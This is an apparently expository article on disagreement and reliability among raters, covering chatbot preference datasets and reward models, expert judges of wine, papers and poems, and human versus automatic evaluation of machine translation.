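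Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Diverging Preferences* about the data used to train chatbots. They recovered the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including ratings left out of the published version of HelpSteer2. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair of answers in MultiPref has four ratings, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. In 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

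The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In a fifth of the MultiPref sample, both answers refused the request and raters disagreed about which refusal was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

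The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and they agreed only moderately about them (kappa was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other). Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length, so even if a rater chose at random, the result would look like a disagreement about length. Repeat ratings would help settle the matter. The study does show that many pairs that divided raters contain a difference about which sensible people could disagree, so a developer shouldn't assume that the minority was careless.

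Testing whether raters have stable tastes requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several public datasets on this point. An influential early dataset from Anthropic doesn't link ratings to raters. PRISM does, for 1,500 people, but has only one rater per prompt. In DICES, several people judged each conversation, but only for safety. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore compare people on the same prompt and follow one person across many prompts.

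The same team surveyed 15,000 people in those five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written some of the answers to express traditional or secular values, or to emphasise either security or self-expression. In every country, some people leaned towards each combination of values. But only about 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these values, so people would have appeared to differ somewhat even if everyone had chosen at random.

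The survey also exposed a problem with ordinary preference data. In response to "I'm struggling with a loss", one person may want an answer that mentions faith and another a secular one. If a model offers only secular answers, neither can express that preference. Their choices will depend on minor differences in wording, and a real difference in values will be missing from the data or look like noise. This may be common, since the 21 language models in the study leaned heavily towards secular and self-expressive answers in English.

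### What a reward model loses when raters are divided

Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer answer A, and the other 40 always prefer B. In a second group of 100, every rater is unsure and picks A with probability 0.6 each time. A developer collects one choice from each person and trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on those choices.

If p is the probability that the model assigns to A, its average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The penalty is smallest when 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. The expected result is the same for both groups.

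Inter-rater agreement is also the same in both groups, since two different raters agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The difference appears only when the same person rates the pair twice. Everyone in the first group repeats their choice, while only 52 per cent of the second group do.

The developer then trains the main model to earn a high reward. Because A scores higher, the model learns to produce answers like A. In the first group, 40 people now always get the answer they like less, although a model that knew their preferences could have satisfied all 100. The second group has no stable preferences for such a model to learn. If the first group had split 50 to 50, the two answers would have scored the same, just as they would if everyone had found them equally good.

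Pooling the choices by majority makes things worse, because a 60 to 40 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. The label for this pair becomes A, and the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so nothing in the training data keeps the gap at 0.41.

Dividing the gap by a number for how noisy the choices are does not by itself repair the model, because choices alone cannot separate the gap from the noise. For example, a gap of 0.41 with noise of 1 and a gap of 0.82 with noise of 2 both predict 60 per cent. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves this limitation for a model of this type. Ratings of how strong each preference is can separate the two numbers, but only if the comparisons for a prompt meet certain conditions, which was true for 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data.

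### Predicting the spread of ratings or choosing a jury

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. The model counts a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. It learns to match all the ratings for a pair instead of the majority choice.

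In this model, two pairs can both have a 60 per cent chance that the difference favours A but have very different predicted ratings. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties about two thirds of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 40 per cent of raters will strongly prefer A and 23 per cent will strongly prefer B. A developer could treat the responses in the first pair as roughly equal and examine the second pair more closely.

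In tests on MultiPref, ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual rating. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed, where guessing would score 50 per cent. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 46 per cent. The new model scored 62 per cent, so it did better but still misjudged many pairs. Both models predicted individual choices with the same accuracy, 66 per cent.

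*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a collection of reward models, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. In the example, six models out of ten would prefer A. A developer could use the other four to train a model that produces answers like B. But six models would also prefer A if all the raters were merely unsure, and the collection would then represent two camps that don't exist.

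Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict how each individual rater would label an item. The developer decides which kinds of people sit on a jury and in what proportions, and the system fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted votes. A hospital that wanted summaries for its doctors could fill all twelve seats with doctors. A newspaper could choose a mixture of its readers and see that a summary had won by a predicted seven votes to five.

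A jury-based system works only if the dataset identifies the raters and has enough ratings from each to predict their votes. If a rater mostly answered without paying attention, the system will predict careless votes for that rater. The developer also has to decide openly who should be on the jury, whereas developers who use majority voting often make that decision without noticing, by hiring whoever is available.

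## When does expertise make a rating more reliable?

Developers who can choose their raters often choose experts, expecting them to notice more and agree with each other more than other people do. Psychologists have found that experienced people judge very well in some professions but do little better than beginners in others.

### Two conditions for skilled judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes two conditions that people need to develop trustworthy intuitions. Certain cues in the environment must reliably go with certain outcomes, and people must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made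 good decisions under time pressure.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, because infections cause visible changes in a baby and a blood test soon shows whether the nurse was right. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the test came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

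Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee reliable judgement. Neither does confidence, since a lucky guess can feel just like a skilled judgement. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at only some of a profession's tasks "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but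 much worse at detecting fraud.

Translators, wine judges and literary critics probably have fractionated expertise too.

| | Good cues and clear feedback | Weak cues or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Is the date right? | Is a clumsy sentence worse than a small omission? |
| Wine judge | Has a bad cork spoiled the wine? | Does the wine deserve silver or gold? |
| Literary critic | Does the plot contradict itself? | Is this novel better than that one? |

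An editor can point to the original text to show a translator that a date is wrong, but no similar check can show a wine judge that a silver medal should have been gold. The judge mostly learns what other judges thought, which teaches newcomers to agree with their colleagues whether or not the colleagues are right. A book critic also finds out how well a book sells, but sales depend on many things besides quality, including reviews. A critic whose praise makes a book popular helps create the sales that seem to confirm the review, much as the typhoid doctor caused the cases he predicted.

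### Wine judges who tasted the same wine three times

If a wine judge's medals reflect a skill, the judge should give the same wine the same medal twice. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested this over four years, with 65 to 70 judges each year. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including sets of three samples poured from the same bottle. The judges didn't know which samples were identical.

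Only about 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. That figure may slightly understate their consistency, because a small change in score can move a wine from silver to gold. But another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

Experience doesn't seem to make a judge's ratings reliable. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test of whether a judge gives similar awards to identical wines more often than expected by chance. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time.

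Inconsistency makes judgements less accurate even when the judge's general approach is sound. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out a formula that predicted the clinician's diagnoses from the scores. The formula contained only the clinician's own habits but applied them the same way every time, and on new patients it was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

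### Two committees and the same papers

Unlike wine judges, reviewers of scientific papers can spend hours on each item, explain their scores and discuss them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the 2014 results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Each group ran the conference in the year of the test it reports.

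| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one chose 29 for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

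The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed, because the 580 papers that neither accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without these, kappa falls to 0.31. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no clear change in consistency. By 2025 they had more than doubled again, to 21,575 according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so the results may not describe the conference today.

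Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. Their model divides the score into the opinion of the paper that all reviewers share (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24) and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After adjusting for generosity, personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores.

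Cortes and Lawrence say that this split predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' scores, close to the 0.55 they observed. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Each committee had at least three, and for the average of three the Spearman–Brown formula gives 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75. The committees therefore agreed less than the model implies. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make some of their agreement specific to that committee. Discussion did little to bring separate committees closer together in 2021, when their scores correlated at 0.575 at first and 0.586 at the end.

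The papers had no answer key, but by 2021 Cortes and Lawrence could count how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores were almost unrelated to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, which resembles Hodgson's finding about wines.

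Citations are a poor measure of quality, since researchers also cite papers because the topic is fashionable. Accepted papers also have a narrower range of scores than submissions as a whole, which makes any relationship between scores and citations harder to detect. But the reviewers did miss some influential work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

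### Poems rated by poets and students

When there is no answer key, creativity researchers have a standard way of using experts, the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Participants make something, such as a poem or a collage, usually in response to the same prompt. Experts in that field then rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. They work alone, and the researchers give them no checklist, training or definition of creativity. If the experts agree well enough, the researchers use their average rating as the measure of creativity.

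Experts are expensive, so Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether students could replace them as raters. They gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a short science-fiction poem modelled on the haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, compare the results with those of a similar study of short stories. The table shows the reliability of each panel's average rating, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.

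| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of all 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between the experts and all 106 students | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.33 for one poet and 0.12 for one student, so it would take about 37 students to match the reliability of the ten poets.

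But adding more students would not reproduce the poets' ratings. The correlation between two panels should be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for poems is √(0.83 × 0.94) = 0.88. The actual correlation was 0.22, so the students had a fairly stable standard that was only weakly related to the poets'. For stories, the expected maximum was 0.92 and the actual correlation was 0.71, so the two standards overlapped much more.

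Small groups of students can be unreliable judges even of stories. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random groups of ten from the 106 students. The correlation between a group's ratings and those of the professional writers averaged 0.56 but ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. The study also included 41 English teachers, trainee teachers and students who worked on creativity research. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the professional writers' ratings. For these stories, at least, raters needed some relevant experience but didn't need to be professional writers.

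### Three things an expert can add

An expert may detect errors that other people miss, share a standard with other experts, or predict what an audience will like. An expert who does one of these things doesn't always do the others.

The poets shared a standard, since one poet was almost three times as reliable as one student, but that standard was not much use for predicting the students' ratings. The students rated creativity, not enjoyment, so this doesn't quite test whether poets can predict what the public likes. A film study by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues in 2009 comes closer. According to Kaufman and Baer, it asked 129 students to rate 680 films and compared their ratings with those on review websites. The students' ratings correlated at 0.43 with professional critics' and at 0.65 with those of users of IMDb, a website where anyone can rate films. IMDb users' ratings are apparently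 a better guide than critics' to what students think of a film. In their study of poems, Kaufman and colleagues likewise suggest that a studio interested in ticket sales may do better to ask novices than experts.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because only some of them have detected an error. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered them fatally flawed.

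Averaging is a bad way to combine judgements of this kind. If one reviewer finds a mistake in a proof and three others miss it, the paper's average score may be high even though the proof is wrong. The organisers sensibly accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. But in two further cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

### Do experts agree because they are right?

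Sceptics can argue that experts agree because they trained in the same way. Poets who attended similar workshops and read the same magazines may have learned to admire the same things, in which case their agreement would not be evidence of how good the poems are.

Kaufman and Baer take nearly the opposite view, that the most valid judgement of creativity at any time is the collective opinion of recognised experts, who "define, through their collective wisdom, what is creative" in their field. They allow that later experts may judge differently. But if today's experts define creativity, no evidence could show that they are wrong today, and the technique is valid by definition. The technique is a reasonable way to find out what poets value, but it doesn't give other readers a reason to value the same things.

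Many researchers who use the technique seem to leave the question open. A review of 84 studies found that most focused on whether the judges were consistent, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. Fein and colleagues, who built the collection of paired Reddit stories, cite Amabile's work as evidence that experts respond to a signal of quality that a model could learn. High agreement suggests that there is something to learn, but a model could learn a fashion the judges share as easily as it could learn quality.

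Raters may need little training to agree closely with experts. In 2005, Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed five people with training in psychology some drawings along with experts' ratings of those drawings. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.90 with those of five artists. They may have learned to see what artists see, or only what artists tend to rate highly. It is also unclear how much the training helped, since untrained raters' scores in one of Amabile's studies had already correlated at 0.69 with experts' scores on children's drawings.

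Some evidence counts against the sceptics. Kaufman and Baer report that psychologists who study creativity, and who presumably had not trained as poets, gave poems ratings that correlated at 0.87 with creative writers' ratings. Older studies found that art experts from different cultures also tend to agree. Shared training at a single school or workshop can't explain these results, though the raters may still have absorbed some of the same ideas about art.

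The best evidence that experts do more than repeat their training comes from tasks where somebody can check the answer. When researchers interviewed nurses who had spotted infections early, they found that some of the signs the nurses relied on had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, so the nurses can't have learned them from a standard textbook. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The blood tests that checked for infection didn't depend on anyone's training. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a proof can likewise show it to people who had missed it, and in Hume's story the key at the bottom of the cask proved the two wine tasters right.

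No test can show whether one error-free poem is better than another. A developer who hires experts should therefore ask them to report specific errors separately from their overall scores, which only show what that group of experts values. Someone can then check each reported error, even if only one expert noticed it.

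## Who can judge a translation?

A Microsoft team announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did. Raters scored the system's translations and human translations of the same texts. The team counted the system as equal to people if the two sets of scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

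Erratic raters make this test easier for the machine to pass. Suppose the human translations are really better by 2 points out of 100, and the difference between the two scores for a sentence has a standard deviation of 25. Over 400 sentences, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√400 = 1.25. The 2-point gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require, so the machine passes. If more careful raters halved the standard deviation, the same gap would be 3.2 standard errors, and the machine would fail.

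Antonio Toral and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), with professional translators and non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with each other more and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. Some of the Chinese texts were themselves translations from English, and the machine scored higher on these, perhaps because their structure was already close to English. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better, even in Microsoft's own ratings.

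In a 2018 paper, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk objected to rating sentences in isolation. Professional translators in their study preferred human translations more strongly when comparing whole documents than when comparing single sentences. Some errors only show up in context. Chinese often leaves out the subject, for example, so "He said he would resign" may look fine until the previous sentence shows that the speaker is a woman.

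The human translation in such a comparison also has to be good. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes the 2018 competition at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, where an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation. Raters had complained that some of the human translations were badly formed, so the result doesn't show that the system matched a good translator.

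A good human translation can also lose points unfairly. In one part of the 2019 competition, raters compared English translations with a reference translation, either alongside the German original or instead of it. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that raters may have marked down a second human translation for differing from the reference, which would have helped the best machine system tie with it.

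### How MQM and ESA work

Under MQM, raters score a translation by identifying its errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that many later studies follow. Raters read the document in segments, usually sentences or paragraphs, and mark the words that contain an error. They then classify the error, for example as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, and rate its severity. Lower scores are better: a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Purely subjective objections add nothing, and a segment too garbled to analyse adds 25.

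In the earlier German sentence, a man was late because his train had been cancelled. A system might translate this as "He came too late, because his train had been delayed."

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| delayed | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| came too late | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| the comma | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

A rater would probably find no errors in "They cancelled his train, so he didn't get there on time", which would give it an MQM score of 0, the best possible. Its BLEU score against the reference used earlier was also 0, but on BLEU that is the worst possible score.

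Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They didn't measure how much more readers mind a major error than a minor one.

ESA (Error Span Annotation) is simpler. The rater marks each error as major or minor without classifying it, and gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Researchers compare systems by this score, not by the marked errors, so the marking serves mainly to make the rater look closely. Two raters who mark the same errors in the train sentence could still give it 50 and 70. MQM prevents this by fixing the weights in advance, but its raters can still disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is.

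### Professional translators and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues had translations from the 2020 WMT competition rated again, using ten sets in each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. Two or three of the sets in each pair were by people. Six professional translators per language pair rated all ten sets with MQM. A separate group of six professionals and a crowd of lay raters used a plain scale from 0 to 6. The table shows where each method ranked three of the translations.

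| | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B, Chinese–English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (machine), Chinese–English | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| Reworded human translation, English–German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese–English, the two human translations averaged 3.4 and 3.6 MQM error points per segment, compared with 5.0 for the best machine translation. The original ratings for that language pair came from crowd workers who compared each output with a reference translation, and their ranking was negatively correlated with the professionals'.

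Raters had previously marked down reworded translations like this one, perhaps because rewording makes a translation harder to check against the source. The new results support that explanation. Professionals could evidently tell that the unusual wording was correct, while less skilled raters seem to have preferred literal translations.

Professionals differed in strictness too. The strictest of the six Chinese–English raters gave an average of 6.3 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.5. This difference was bigger than the one between human and machine translations. But each rater scored all ten translations of the same documents, so strictness had little effect on the ranking.

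Almost all the automatic metrics in the study agreed with the professionals' ranking of the machines more closely than the original human ratings did. The metrics were much worse at recognising good human translations. When human translations were included in the comparison, the average correlation between the metrics' rankings and the professionals' fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese–English. The metrics of 2020 could therefore help a developer choose between two machines, but they were little use for deciding whether machines had caught up with people.

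### Skill, time or protocol?

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that even the standard expert ratings are made too quickly. Earlier studies reported median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 seconds for MQM. The team recruited 13 professional translators through tests and interviews and let them work without time pressure. For each of 497 English segments from the 2024 WMT competition, the translators rated eight Russian translations, seven by leading systems and one by a person.

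These translators used a new protocol called RATE, which has about ten error categories, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A control group of native Russian speakers with advanced English used ESA. They didn't need a degree or experience in translation.

| | WMT raters, ESA | Control group, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
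| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Statistically distinct groups among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The original ratings showed no significant differences among seven of the eight translations. The professional translators separated nearly all of them and marked about seven times as many errors.

The protocol explains little of this difference. The control group followed almost the same procedure as the WMT raters and marked five times as many errors, though it had some extra help, including examples of typical English–Russian errors. In a separate trial reported in *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave professional translators clearer ESA guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with labelled steps. The errors they marked rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment, and the average difference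 between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. These gains are useful but far smaller than the fivefold difference in the Russian study.

Formal training doesn't explain most of the difference either, since the control group didn't need any. The professional translators marked 1.3 more errors per segment than the control group, but almost none of the extra errors were major. The translators may have been better at noticing subtle problems, or the more detailed protocol may have encouraged them to mark problems that ESA raters left unmarked.

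Time looks more important. Dividing the average number of errors by the median time gives roughly 1.1 errors a minute for the WMT raters and 1.4 for the control group, so the control group seems to have found more errors mainly by looking for longer. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that time matters. Professional translators reviewed their own completed MQM ratings under the same protocol. Their skill had not changed, but they added 30 per cent more errors for Chinese–English and 41 per cent more for English–German, and deleted only about a tenth of the old ones.

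Skill still matters, since crowd workers and professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study produced different rankings using the same 0–6 scale, although the professionals may also have taken longer. Raters who care about the task probably notice more and work more slowly. Telling some raters to hurry and others to take their time would help to separate these effects, but none of these studies did this.

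More marks don't necessarily mean better ratings, because some marks may be mistaken. The professional translators marked only 65 per cent of the errors the control group had found. They must have missed some of the rest and disagreed that others were errors. Pairs of raters within the control group overlapped on 59 per cent. Popov and colleagues accept that nobody can measure the quality of these ratings objectively. The results show that unhurried raters can distinguish systems that hurried raters can't, but they don't show that the unhurried raters' ranking is right.

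Scoring fluency and accuracy separately also changed how the human translation compared with the machine translations. It ranked first for fluency, with 87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine, but third for accuracy, with 80.8 against 83.7. Which translation is better overall depends on how much a reader values fluency and accuracy.

In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, on English–Japanese translation, professional translators who saw three translations at a time gave the human one 81.3 out of 100 and the one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2. In 2021, professional translators always preferred the human version. They no longer always do, so researchers can't assume that a rater who puts a machine first has made a mistake.

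### Are automatic raters as good as people?

If careful human rating takes six minutes per segment, an automatic rater that did as well would be very valuable. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) took one set of professional MQM ratings as ground truth and measured how closely other human raters and automatic metrics reproduced it. To keep the comparison fair to the metrics, it used only segments for which the ground-truth ratings and the other human ratings came from different people.

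The table shows how accurately the human raters and some of the leading automatic raters ranked translation systems, compared with the ground-truth ranking.

| Test | Automatic rater | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | BLEURT-0.2: 86.8% | 96.5%, 90.4% (MQM) |
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-23-QE-XXL: 94.9% | 94.5%, 92.6% (MQM) |
| English–German, 2023 | GEMBA-MQM: 94.5% | 93.5%, 93.2%, 88.9% (MQM) |
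| English–Spanish, 2024 | CometKiwi-XXL: 86.1% | 80.1% (ESA) |

By 2022 the automatic raters had matched human raters, and they often did better at ranking different translations of the same segment. One automatic rater, GEMBA-MQM, is GPT-4 with instructions to mark errors. But Proietti and colleagues think it is premature to conclude that automatic raters judge translations as well as people do.

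One reason is that some human ratings may have been poor. In the 2023 English–German test, most human raters were statistically tied with simple word-matching metrics such as BLEU. Only 145 segments were suitable for the comparison, so the estimates may be unreliable. One of the measures also seems to favour raters who give finely graded scores, as metrics do, over people who use a few round numbers.

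The tests may also be too easy. In the 2024 test, a program that scored translations only on fluency, not meaning, ranked level with the human ESA raters. It could not have detected an error such as 12 March becoming 21 March. If such a program can match people, the test contains too few differences in accuracy to show whether a rater understands the source. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...".

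Finally, a metric trained on past ratings may reproduce the raters' habits. If those raters were unusually strict about style, for instance, a metric that copied them would score higher than a more balanced human rater. Its high score would show how well it imitated those raters, and other translators might disagree with its judgements.

Competition also gives developers a reason to exploit the metrics. Some translation systems produce many candidates and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour such systems and says the human ranking will replace those scores.

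### An AI rater in 70 language pairs

Many studies of automatic raters cover only a few major languages. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple tested four general-purpose language models on many more. They used MQM ratings of web pages in 70 language pairs, WMT's 2023 MQM ratings in two, and its 2025 ESA ratings in 14. They gave each model an adapted version of the human raters' guidelines, then replaced each set of human ratings in turn with the model's and checked whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose or fell.

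The table counts the cases where a model agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with one another, and those where it agreed significantly less. There was no clear difference in the remaining cases. The ESA results cover 44 combinations of language pair and type of text.

| | MQM: more | MQM: less | ESA: more | ESA: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 of 70 | 7 | 8 of 44 | 20 |
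| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |

The MQM results for Gemini and GPT-OSS are less impressive given where the models did well. Of Gemini's 25 successes, 20 were in language pairs that didn't include English, such as Japanese–Korean, where the standard was low because people agreed with each other least. Agreement among people, and between people and models, was below the conventional minimum of 0.667 for nearly all language pairs. Almaghout and colleagues accept that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult task, but warn that beating unreliable raters doesn't show that a model can replace them.

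For English–Hindi and English–Thai, two sets of human MQM ratings barely agreed, or agreed even less than chance would produce. Gemini's ratings agreed much better with one set than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that something went wrong with the other set, and that a model could help flag such problems for investigation. A person would still have to look at the translations, since the model might share the mistakes of the set it agreed with.

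The models were weakest on minor errors. The researchers compared marked errors by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a rater marks most of the errors that another rater marked and few others. In WMT's 2023 data, people scored 0.45 with each other on major errors and 0.33 on minor ones. The models scored 0.31 to 0.43 with people on major errors, but only 0.12 to 0.17 on minor ones. In the 70-language data, Gemini scored slightly higher than people on major errors (0.24 versus 0.20) but lower on minor ones (0.19 versus 0.27).

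This weakness matters more as translation improves, because good systems rarely make major errors and differ mainly in their minor ones. An AI rater that misses minor errors may still be able to identify a bad system, but not which of two excellent systems is better.

About 60 per cent of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in books and news broadcasts. Human raters and models were both instructed to score such translations 0. The human raters did so, and their alpha was above 0.90. But the models gave many of these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, so their agreement with the human raters was worse than chance.

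The high human agreement mostly shows that Egyptians can recognise Egyptian Arabic, which is much easier than deciding whether an accurate translation deserves 75 or 85. For English–Maasai, where there was no such easy distinction to make, agreement was very low for everyone.

The study tested each of its four models with only one prompt, and two had step-by-step reasoning switched off. More capable models now exist and may do better. The Egyptian result still shows why a developer should test an AI rater on each language before relying on it, since good results in German would not have revealed the problem.

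### Why the two studies disagree

Proietti and colleagues found that automatic raters performed as well as people, while Almaghout and colleagues found both unreliable. The studies measured different things. Proietti and colleagues mostly tested metrics trained on human translation ratings, in a few widely studied language pairs, and checked whether they ranked systems or translations correctly. Almaghout and colleagues asked general-purpose models to rate individual segments and checked whether the scores themselves matched.

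A rater that scores individual segments poorly can still rank systems well, because random errors average out. Suppose an AI rater's score for a single segment is typically off by 20 points in either direction, which makes any one score almost useless. Over 1,000 segments, the error in a system's average shrinks to about 20/√1000 = 0.6 points, which is small enough to rank two systems that are 3 points apart.

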